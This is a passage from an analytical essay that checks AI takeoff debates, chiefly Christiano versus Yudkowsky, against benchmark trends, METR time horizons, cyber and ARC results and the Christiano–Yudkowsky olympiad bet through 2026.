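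The bend may have come earlier. A previous test by Epoch AI put the ECI speed-up in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The scores of non-reasoning models also suggest an earlier bend. Their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, not far short of the 14 points a year for reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in each direction, so the flat first year may be partly measurement error. But something other than visible reasoning also seems to have been speeding up AI, and developers changed several things in the same few months.

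Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. Without such units, he thinks, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or whether one model was a big leap.

The maths index shows what he means. It treats the chance that a model solves a problem as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of θ multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by the same amount. This is a sensible way to define equal steps, but those steps may not be equally important in the world. Expressing jumps in years helps a little, because a year means the same thing on every chart. It doesn't remove the problem, because changing the scale can turn a straight trend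 line into a curve.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find where it crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, and the AI itself usually takes much less time.

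The first version of this measure showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version with 228 tasks, up from 170, and more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer.

| Period | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, January 2026 version | Growth per year, January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
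| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

With models up to April 2026 included, *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives METR's fitted doubling times for the time horizon as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so the later models have barely changed the trend. Like the ECI, the horizon has been growing faster since about 2024.

Part of the difference between versions comes from the choice of tasks. The new task set lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% to 57%, depending on the version of GPT-4, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes progress over the same period look faster. Individual estimates are also very rough. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. That range covers about two doublings, or more than a year of progress at the long-run rate, so it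 would hide a jump of a few months' progress in one model.

AI Impacts' thresholds are also demanding when the underlying trend is fast. At the long-run rate, a jump ten years ahead of the trend would mean nearly 19 extra doublings. Starting from GPT-4o's horizon of five or six minutes, this would have produced a model able to finish tasks that take an expert most of a career. AI could change the world with a much smaller jump.

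FOOM, however, would pass easily. If each doubling of the horizon counts as a doubling of capability, which is debatable, the 60 doublings in a week that Hanson thought it required would take 32 years at the long-run rate. By comparison, o1 beat the old ECI trend by only 1.3 years.

### Redwood Research's forecast

People who expected reinforcement learning to produce a bigger jump could test this in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies were about to scale up reinforcement learning enormously, and several were finishing training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He thought this might plausibly bring the time horizon to eight hours by about August.

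In August, he reviewed the result in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The companies had done both things, but no very large jump had followed. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon's doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He noted that the faster rate in 2025 could come from a single bump when o3 arrived, with progress near its usual rate afterwards.

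Greenblatt concluded that the next two years would probably feel fairly steady, with a doubling time of about 170 days. He lowered his probability that AI could automate all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and thought that reaching that point before 2028 would mostly require a trend-breaking advance.

He was right that the most extreme version hadn't happened. Even Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, in November, was well short of eight hours. But he seems to have shifted a bit too far towards expecting slow progress, partly because the measurements he relied on were too low. METR later raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. On the revised figures, the horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November.

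His 170-day forecast then fell behind actual progress. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon, it implies a horizon of under ten hours by April 2026. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that the tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The model had presumably reached about 16 hours.

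Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026, revised its author's forecast for that year from progress a bit slower than in 2025 to progress a decent amount faster. So far the ECI gives this only weak support. The record rose by 12.4 points in the year to December 2025 and by 7.4 in the following six months, a slightly faster pace. But by mid-August no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten the June record, which was then two points below the trend line. The data end before the release of the autumn's strongest models.

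### A bent curve or one more input

Defenders of the discontinuity view can point out that a forecaster who extended the ECI trend in the summer of 2024 would have been nearly three years too slow by June 2026. The cause, a change in method that made existing systems much more useful, also resembled what Yudkowsky had described. Few gradualists had forecast when such a change would come or how much difference it would make.

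Gradualists reply that the change arrived as Christiano had said such changes would. The first version was weak, hardly better than the old trend allowed, and stronger versions followed every few months as developers put more computation into the same method. Chip improvements, larger training runs and better algorithms had all kept earlier trends going, and reinforcement learning could be the next such improvement. Since it came into use, progress has followed a new trend line about as straight as the old one.

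Reasoning models also spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one in January 2025 that scored higher than o1-preview had four months earlier, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March. The invention gave OpenAI a lead of a few months, which fits Hanson's expectation that useful tricks leak.

The gradualist reading seems better supported overall, but it has to allow the rate of progress to double within a year or so, because trends did not continue at their old rate in 2024. This version gives less warning than people usually want from gradualism, and someone who holds it should be ready for the rate to double again.

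That may already be happening at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks working with access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so this would be a second change of slope. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

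The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A company catching up with its rivals will also improve faster than the frontier. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ramez Naam had made that argument about Claude Mythos Preview. On Naam's figures, the model broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for all companies together. Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis meant much. Outsiders can't settle the question easily, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

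If AI is causing most of the acceleration, the speed-up could feed on itself, like the reinvested interest in Yudkowsky's comparison. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation would then reach superintelligence within a year. A doubled rate at one company is equally compatible with that path and with Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it.

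### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest candidate for a jump in level in 2026 is in hacking. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Yudkowsky's side has treated the model as an example of a company developing a dangerous ability by accident, so it matters whether the ability actually jumped.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later the same month, was about three months ahead. Comparisons that found the two models about equal often relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored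 close to the maximum.

These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, for example by getting a program to run an attacker's code. Mythos Preview could often do this, while earlier models rarely could. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in it is weaker. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

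Seven months is far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years for even a moderate jump. But it is large relative to a trend that was little more than a year old, and it may be long enough to matter in computer security. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports a UK government estimate that AI's cyber abilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. If that estimate is right, seven months is nearly two doublings, and defenders who planned around the trend lost that much time to prepare.

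The podcast host Rob Wiblin argued in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the practical effects of AI hacking can jump even when the measured curve is smooth, as Yudkowsky had argued about loss. Aeroplanes, for example, got steadily faster and flew steadily further after 1903, but ships still held the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. When one finally did in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. By AI Impacts' count, this put the speed of delivering a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of trend. Grace observes that someone who tracks the right quantity, in this case the range of planes, can predict such jumps. For hacking, the right quantity might be how many steps of an attack a model can complete in a row.

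### ARC-AGI-3

The biggest jump of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March. People could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models at the time scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. In November, ARC Prize verified that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

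Nobody can say how many years ahead of trend this was, because the test was too new to have one. The starting score is also less informative than it looks, because a test made of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI will start near zero almost by design, and any later success will look like a leap. The older ARC-AGI-2 gives a slightly longer view. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

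Even on the stricter figure, the rise from at most 1% to 70.3% was very fast. It took the odds of success from 1:99 or worse to more than 2:1, nearly eight doublings in eight months. Supporters of the discontinuity view can fairly say that no curve available in March would have predicted it. A gradualist can answer that the scores of models between March and September might fill in the curve, and that weaker models may have been making progress that a score near zero couldn't show, as the experiments with hints found for school maths.

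Both setups used the same model, so the 30-point gap between them came from the surrounding software. A developer can therefore produce a sudden rise by improving that software, without training a better model. The adapted result shows what the whole system can do, which matters most for its practical effects, while the standard result allows a fairer comparison between companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released the same month, led on the standard setup with 79%, so OpenAI's perfect score on the adapted one did not mean that it had pulled ahead of its closest rival.

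## The olympiad bet and what it was agreed to show

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on in 2021 and found only the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In February 2022 Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, along with the conclusions he would draw if he lost. He lost in July 2025. Readers can check later claims about the result against those conclusions.

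### The terms

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, worth seven points each. They must write full proofs, and a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point. Roughly the top 8% win gold. Epoch AI found that full marks on four problems were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, while the other seven required five.

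Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold at any of the four International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs) from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contestants' time limits. The two men took most of the terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build such an AI. That challenge also required developers to publish the AI's code before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky thought this rule might disqualify an AI that could win gold, so he forecast only whether an AI would have that ability.

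Christiano mostly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems, and gave it only a 4% chance of doing so. He thought a gold medal was more likely because luck could help. Some IMO problems are nearly mechanical, and computers can solve most of the geometry by brute force. With four contests to try, an AI would probably get at least one easy set of problems. He put the chance of AI winning a silver or bronze but no gold at about 20%, and said this wouldn't change his mind about anything.

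### One bit against an eighth of a bit

A forecaster earns one bit of credit for giving the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival gave it. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so if an AI won, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%.

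The unequal stakes were fair in that Christiano was much more likely to win. The bet would break even on average if the chance of gold was about 11.6%, which lies between the two men's forecasts.

Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of 2 if he won, and invited him to name a higher probability in advance. With a higher figure, Yudkowsky would have lost more if no AI won gold. He didn't raise it, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. A commenter who posted an estimate of 30% scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky and 1.9 bits better than Christiano.

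Christiano also did better than many professional forecasters. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of IMO gold by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Christiano's forecast was close to the experts', and he beat the superforecasters by 1.8 bits, a wider margin than his loss to Yudkowsky. However, he worried that people who worked on deep learning might mostly side with Yudkowsky, and he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

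Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, someone who had given the two men equal weight as forecasters should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. One commenter thought this was far too strong, because neither man had put much work into the question. The commenter suggested changing their relative weight by a factor of about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did, and would have changed it more for a win in 2022 than for one in 2025.

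Christiano largely agreed. The factor of 2 follows if one treats the two men as competing experts and adjusts their weights by their forecasts alone. But readers already had other evidence about both men, and the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, not their whole models of AI. Christiano moved the passage to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much. The win then came in the last year that counted, so by the commenter's standard it provided at most about 0.07 bits of evidence.

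### What Christiano said a loss would mean

Christiano expected to learn more from a gold medal about AI than about whom to trust. He said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, roughly a sudden one, from 30% to 50%.

The second change takes the odds of a hard takeoff from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. Combined with his 8% forecast, it also implies how likely he thought gold was in each case:

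- If takeoff was going to be hard, the chance of gold was 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.3, or about 13%.
- If it wasn't, the chance was 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.7, or about 6%.

An AI winning gold would have been a surprise either way. It could have raised his 30% a lot, whereas if no AI had won, his estimate should have dropped only to about 28%.

His reason for the change was that an early gold would suggest that takeoff depends on "sociological facts and engineering effort" more than on the slow, smooth growth of machine learning. If a good team can quickly achieve an ability that had been out of reach for years, the same might be true of other abilities. He also thought that a loss would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

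Christiano also explained what the medal wouldn't show. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so an early success would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Theorem proving also had little economic importance, so a success would be weak evidence about whether companies will invest heavily in valuable kinds of AI before the end. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result could hardly discredit extrapolating trends. Both men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result wouldn't settle any deep disagreement about intelligence. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

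These exclusions cover most of what gradualists claim. They are hard to reconcile with a jump from 30% to 50%, unless one puts a lot of weight on the idea that neglected abilities will improve once somebody works on them.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six olympiad problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score. Apolo, an AI vendor, notes that this was one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the systems took two to three days, so one more point wouldn't have won Yudkowsky the bet.

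Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, to explain how he would judge an AI's result. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to submit a single answer to each problem within the contestants' time limits, and partly correct answers earned nothing. A company couldn't adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

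Christiano also addressed an ambiguity in the deadline. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's own forecast was for an AI built before the July contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% rather than 8% if companies could keep attempting the 2025 problems until December. He didn't think it would be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on those terms, but in that case they hadn't been predicting the same event.

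The ambiguity didn't matter in the end. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both used general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. IMO graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. About 10% of human contestants won gold that year, according to Dawn, and five got full marks.

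The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time that students would also score much higher with several days per problem, reworded questions, or a team leader who picked the best of six answers. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance. His warning about comparing AI with people was sensible, but Christiano's rules already excluded most of those advantages, and Christiano conceded. According to a later comment on the bet, the Manifold market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

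### The hardest problem

Christiano's other forecast, the 4% for the hardest problem, came out in his favour under his rule for identifying that problem. He had set the rule in advance to avoid arguments about which problem was hardest. Problem 6 would normally count, but problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra.

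In 2024 AlphaProof failed on problem 3, which counted as the hardest under the bet because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof did solve problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed, and this may make it look as if Christiano was wrong a year early. The exception for such years seems to have worked as he intended. Epoch AI describes the AI's proof of problem 6 as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. That approach didn't work on problem 3.

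In 2025, problem 6 was a combinatorics problem, so it counted as the hardest. Neither company solved it, and Willison reports that only 6 of the 630 human contestants got full marks on it.

Christiano gets no formal credit for his forecast on the hardest problem, because Yudkowsky never gave a number for it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 10%, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.96 / 0.90), or about 0.09 bits. The forecast is still informative about his reasoning. In 2022 he expected AI to find geometry and certain standard types of equation easy, and original combinatorics very hard. AI's results in 2024 and 2025 mostly followed that pattern.

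One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, had described the pattern even better. They argued in 2022 that the gap between Christiano's two forecasts was too small, giving the example of the 2015 IMO, where an AI might score 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6, on combinatorics. At the 2025 IMO, AI got that score and missed the same kind of problem, though the commenter had pictured a specialised program.

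The unsolved problem also limits how much Christiano had to change his mind. He had said in advance that if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". This happened, so the ratio of 7/3 is an upper limit on his update.

### Were the five problems too easy?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals showed little about progress because the 2025 problems were an unlucky set. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team.

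| Problem in 2025 | Subject | Difficulty rating | Result for both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of extra algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by grinding through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved much as people solve it |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved much as people solve it |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved much as people solve it |
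| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An IMO usually has two hard problems. The 2025 contest had only one, which was one of three since 2000 that Chen rated 50. The other five were rated 25 or lower, which had happened in only one other contest in that period. The results therefore showed that AI's limit lay somewhere between 25 and 50, which people already roughly knew. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. A LessWrong contributor thought AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry might well have won gold on the 2025 set.

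The models had some of the most trouble with the problem that people found easiest. The problem is about lines that cover a triangle of points. A human can see that one line must run along a side, and that removing this line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution explains this step in one sentence, while the models wrote paragraphs of algebra, perhaps because they couldn't picture the triangle.

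Epoch AI found one real gain, in reliability. With a single submission for each problem, the models produced five proofs without a logical gap. Publicly available models were far less reliable. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests language models on new competitions, found that they scored below 40% on the same contest. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 at least once in four tries, but for each try it generated 32 answers and chose between them.

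Epoch AI's analysis is convincing about what people learned in July 2025, but it doesn't reduce what Yudkowsky won. It compared the medals with what AI could do a few months earlier, whereas the bet compared them with what he and Christiano expected in early 2022, when AI could do nothing of the kind. If AI had reached gold-medal standard by May 2025, Christiano's forecast was already wrong by then, and the contest only confirmed it.

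He had more or less said this himself in his comment before the contest, where he wrote that public progress in maths over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. The market stood at 45% around then. If he had accepted that figure, the move from 8% would already have accounted for about two thirds of his eventual surprise, measured in bits.

He had also expected that if he lost, it would be because of an easy set of problems. In 2022 he wrote that AI's chance of gold came mostly from having four attempts, one of which was likely to be quite easy. But he had pictured a traditional theorem prover winning in a year when 28 points were enough for gold. The AIs that won needed 35 points and weren't theorem provers.

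### The surprise was the method

Many people who followed the contest closely were not very surprised that an AI won gold, but were surprised that the AI was a general language model. In its preview, Epoch AI had given a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold, provided Google released its results. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a truly creative solution. Strictly speaking, that 5% event happened, since both companies' models solved problem 3, but the 2025 problem was unusually easy for a problem 3.

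OpenAI said its experimental reasoning model used general-purpose reinforcement learning and much more computation per answer, with no tools and hardly any work specific to the IMO. OpenAI didn't plan to release the model for several months. Google gave its model extra help, including a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach the IMO.

One reader calculated that even this shouldn't have been a surprise. OpenAI's o3, released three months before the contest, could finish tasks that take people 20 minutes with 80% reliability. Companies usually have their models for about six months before releasing them, so there had been about nine months of progress since o3. At the recent rate, task length would have doubled about three times in that period, to 160 minutes. IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. The calculation is rough,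 and the reader made it after hearing the result, but it suggests that the medal was close to the trend for reasoning models, which hardly anyone could have drawn in 2022.

The method matters for takeoff because general training could improve many abilities at once, while building a theorem prover improves only one. Readers disagreed about how general the new training was. OpenAI stressed that proofs in ordinary language are hard to verify because they run to several pages and take experts a long time to grade. If reinforcement learning works for such proofs, it might also work for many other professional tasks that only experts can judge.

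A sceptic on LessWrong replied that a proof isn't hard to verify in the relevant sense, because someone can in principle translate it into a formal language for a computer to check. The sceptic argued that training could exploit this without producing anything useful for running a business or planning a project. The medal alone doesn't show which view is right. The sceptic's doubt about other kinds of work is consistent with the finding that AI progress sped up most clearly in programming and maths, where computers can check the answers.

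Within mathematics, though, AI soon went well beyond contest problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the medal immensely impressive, but noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He didn't think an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly coming soon, but AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

### Full marks in 2026

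A year later, AI solved the hardest problem too. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, also called Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026. The model was the lightest in a family of three. Huawei also announced a perfect score. RedNote said that nobody intervened while its model worked and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. The Standard adds that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to answer within a time limit. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

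Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. A year earlier, only a few unreleased systems had reached 35. This quick spread from the leaders to others fits Hanson's view that rivals soon catch up.

RedNote's model solved all six problems, including the hardest, whichever rule is used to pick it. Christiano's 4% covered the contests up to 2025, so he was right by only one year. He would presumably have given a higher figure for 2026, though probably not a very high one.

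| Contest | Best announced AI score | Problems solved | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 (silver) | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | Specialised systems that took two to three days |
| 2025 | 35 (gold) | 1 to 5 | General language models within the contestants' time limits |
| 2026 | 42 (gold) | All six | Models from several companies |

The scores rose by seven points a year, which suggests gradual progress, although the even steps are partly a coincidence because the difficulty of the problems changes every year. The scores also leave out the drop in solving time from days to hours and the move from specialised systems to general models. Still, AI came close to gold a year before winning it, and won gold a year before getting full marks. Anyone watching from 2024 onwards had plenty of warning, but each step came surprisingly early relative to the 2022 forecasts.

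### How far the medal should move anyone

The bet tested the pace of AI progress better than its smoothness. A commenter returning to it in 2025 admitted to forgetting which views had produced the disagreement, and noted that people often confused a late takeoff with a smooth one because Christiano seemed to expect both. An early gold medal is direct evidence against a late takeoff. It counts against a smooth one only through Christiano's argument about neglected fields, which had weakened by 2025 because several companies were competing for the medal and spending heavily on reinforcement learning for maths. The winning models came out of the same general effort that was improving AI at programming. This looks more like fast progress in a crowded field than like a neglected problem being solved once somebody tried.

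Even at full strength, Christiano's update is about the same size as the one from revenue, in the opposite direction. A gold medal takes someone who starts at 30% on a hard takeoff to even odds. The growth of AI revenue up to August 2026 favours a slow takeoff by a factor of between 1.9 and 3.5, depending on the range one assumes. Dividing by those factors brings the probability back down to between 34% and 22%, roughly where it started. (This treats "hard" and "fast" takeoff as the same thing, which is only approximately right.)

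In spring 2026, Christiano reportedly gave a slow takeoff a 40% chance. That leaves 60% for a takeoff that fails his doubling test, which is more than the 50% he had said a gold medal might bring him to. The faster pace of AI in general could explain the change without any medal.

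## How fast AI crossed the human range, and whether takeoff has begun

The olympiad tests only students who are already very good at mathematics. The whole human range runs from weak performers to the best experts. Yudkowsky long expected AI to cross this range almost at once, and in 2025 he admitted that he had been wrong about how long it would take. Some of his critics count this among their clearest wins. Others think we can learn little from the crossing, because the takeoff the two sides were arguing about hasn't started.

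### The village idiot and Einstein

In 2008 Yudkowsky placed a village idiot and Einstein close together on the scale of intelligence, though people tend to picture them at opposite ends. His scale was longer, with a chimpanzee well below both men and a lot of empty space above them. He was comparing brain designs. Einstein may have had a few helpful genetic tweaks, but his brain had almost the same design as the village idiot's, and the gap between either man and a chimpanzee is far larger.

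Readers took this drawing to mean that AI will get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly, and that a mind could be far above Einstein's. The drawing shows distances, so it expresses the second claim directly. The first claim also assumes that AI moves up the line at a fairly steady speed, so that a short distance takes a short time. The original has no dates or units. A 2015 cartoon by the blogger Tim Urban, which many people remember better, shows AI rising past both men on a nearly vertical curve.

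In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the "tiny gap" idea had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, at least partly out of youthful idealism. But he added that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had clearly bet against him, and that he had won (presumably the olympiad bet). The gap also accounted for less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

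Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, wrote on LessWrong that he had long considered the claim the most obvious way in which Yudkowsky and his allies had been wrong about AI, and that they had never publicly acknowledged the error. Adam Scholl, another contributor, asked what evidence he meant. Scholl had always read the drawing as a point about how little the differences between familiar minds reveal about what is possible. Shlegeris accepted this and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then replied that Shlegeris didn't need to take anything back. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, and that neither of them had been talking about the space above Einstein.

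His admission puzzled some readers, because if AI had only just reached the village idiot's level, nobody in 2025 could know how long it would take to reach Einstein's. His figures were also hard to reconcile. Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, roughly the time from GPT-3 to the olympiad medal. But if the crossing began with GPT-4o or o1, it had lasted about a year and wasn't over.

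### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with a hypothetical toy AI. On January 1 it is as smart as a cow, and by February 1 it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. That date marks the end of AI's crossing of the human range, at least in mathematics. The start date depends on which model one considers the first to reach the level of the "village idiot", the low end of that range.

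| Model taken as the starting point | Released | Months to olympiad gold (July 2025) | Months to the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | About 61 | About 77 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 28 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 | 30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7 | 23 |

Even with the latest starting point, the crossing took 23 months, compared with one month in Alexander's example. His example also starts from a cow, which is below the level of any of these models, so a crossing measured from there would be even longer. Yudkowsky's FOOM, which would take weeks or hours, is even further from the observed pace.

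One commenter who defended him had argued in 2025 that it was too early to call the picture a mistake. Until December 2024 the best language models barely reasoned, and eight months later two of them had won gold. The commenter thought that if AI reached Einstein's level within a couple of years, people would say the picture had aged very well. That forecast now looks good for mathematics. Another commenter went further and said that even if it took ten more years, with a long slump and two major breakthroughs on the way, the curve would be close to vertical.

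This is fair on the scale of AI's whole history, since 23 months is less than 3% of 75 years. But a former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, remembered a much stronger claim, that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The former employee thought that many of MIRI's other predictions made sense only on that assumption. The crossing actually took two to six years, during which companies released many intermediate models and researchers studied their failures. The claim of a quick crossing failed as a forecast of how much time people would have to prepare.

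Alexander's example also included a ring around the sun, and nothing like that has happened. He imagined an AI whose abilities all rise together, so that one good enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis could also start on astronomical engineering. Real AI has been far more uneven. Participants in the 2025 thread doubted that AI was yet as good as the worst professionals in many jobs, if the job includes working alone for weeks and being reliable. They thought it had probably passed the worst therapists and tutors. An AI can therefore be above Einstein on one scale and below the village idiot on another, so the question of when AI crossed the human range has no single answer.

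### Why the crossing took years

The simplest explanation is that the human range is wide. One commenter pointed out that human performance varies enormously, and concluded that the similarity of human brain designs is almost no evidence of how hard it is to get from the worst performer to the best. If so, Yudkowsky's drawing was misleading from the start for every kind of AI.

Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong contributor, attributed the slow part of the crossing to the way language models learn. A few months of training turn a network of random numbers into something like an ordinary person, because the internet has a vast amount of text by ordinary people to imitate. There is no comparable supply of text by geniuses working things out, so further progress depends on researchers finding better data and methods, which takes years. On this account, the slowness reflects a shortage of examples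 and is weak evidence of how far apart the two men are.

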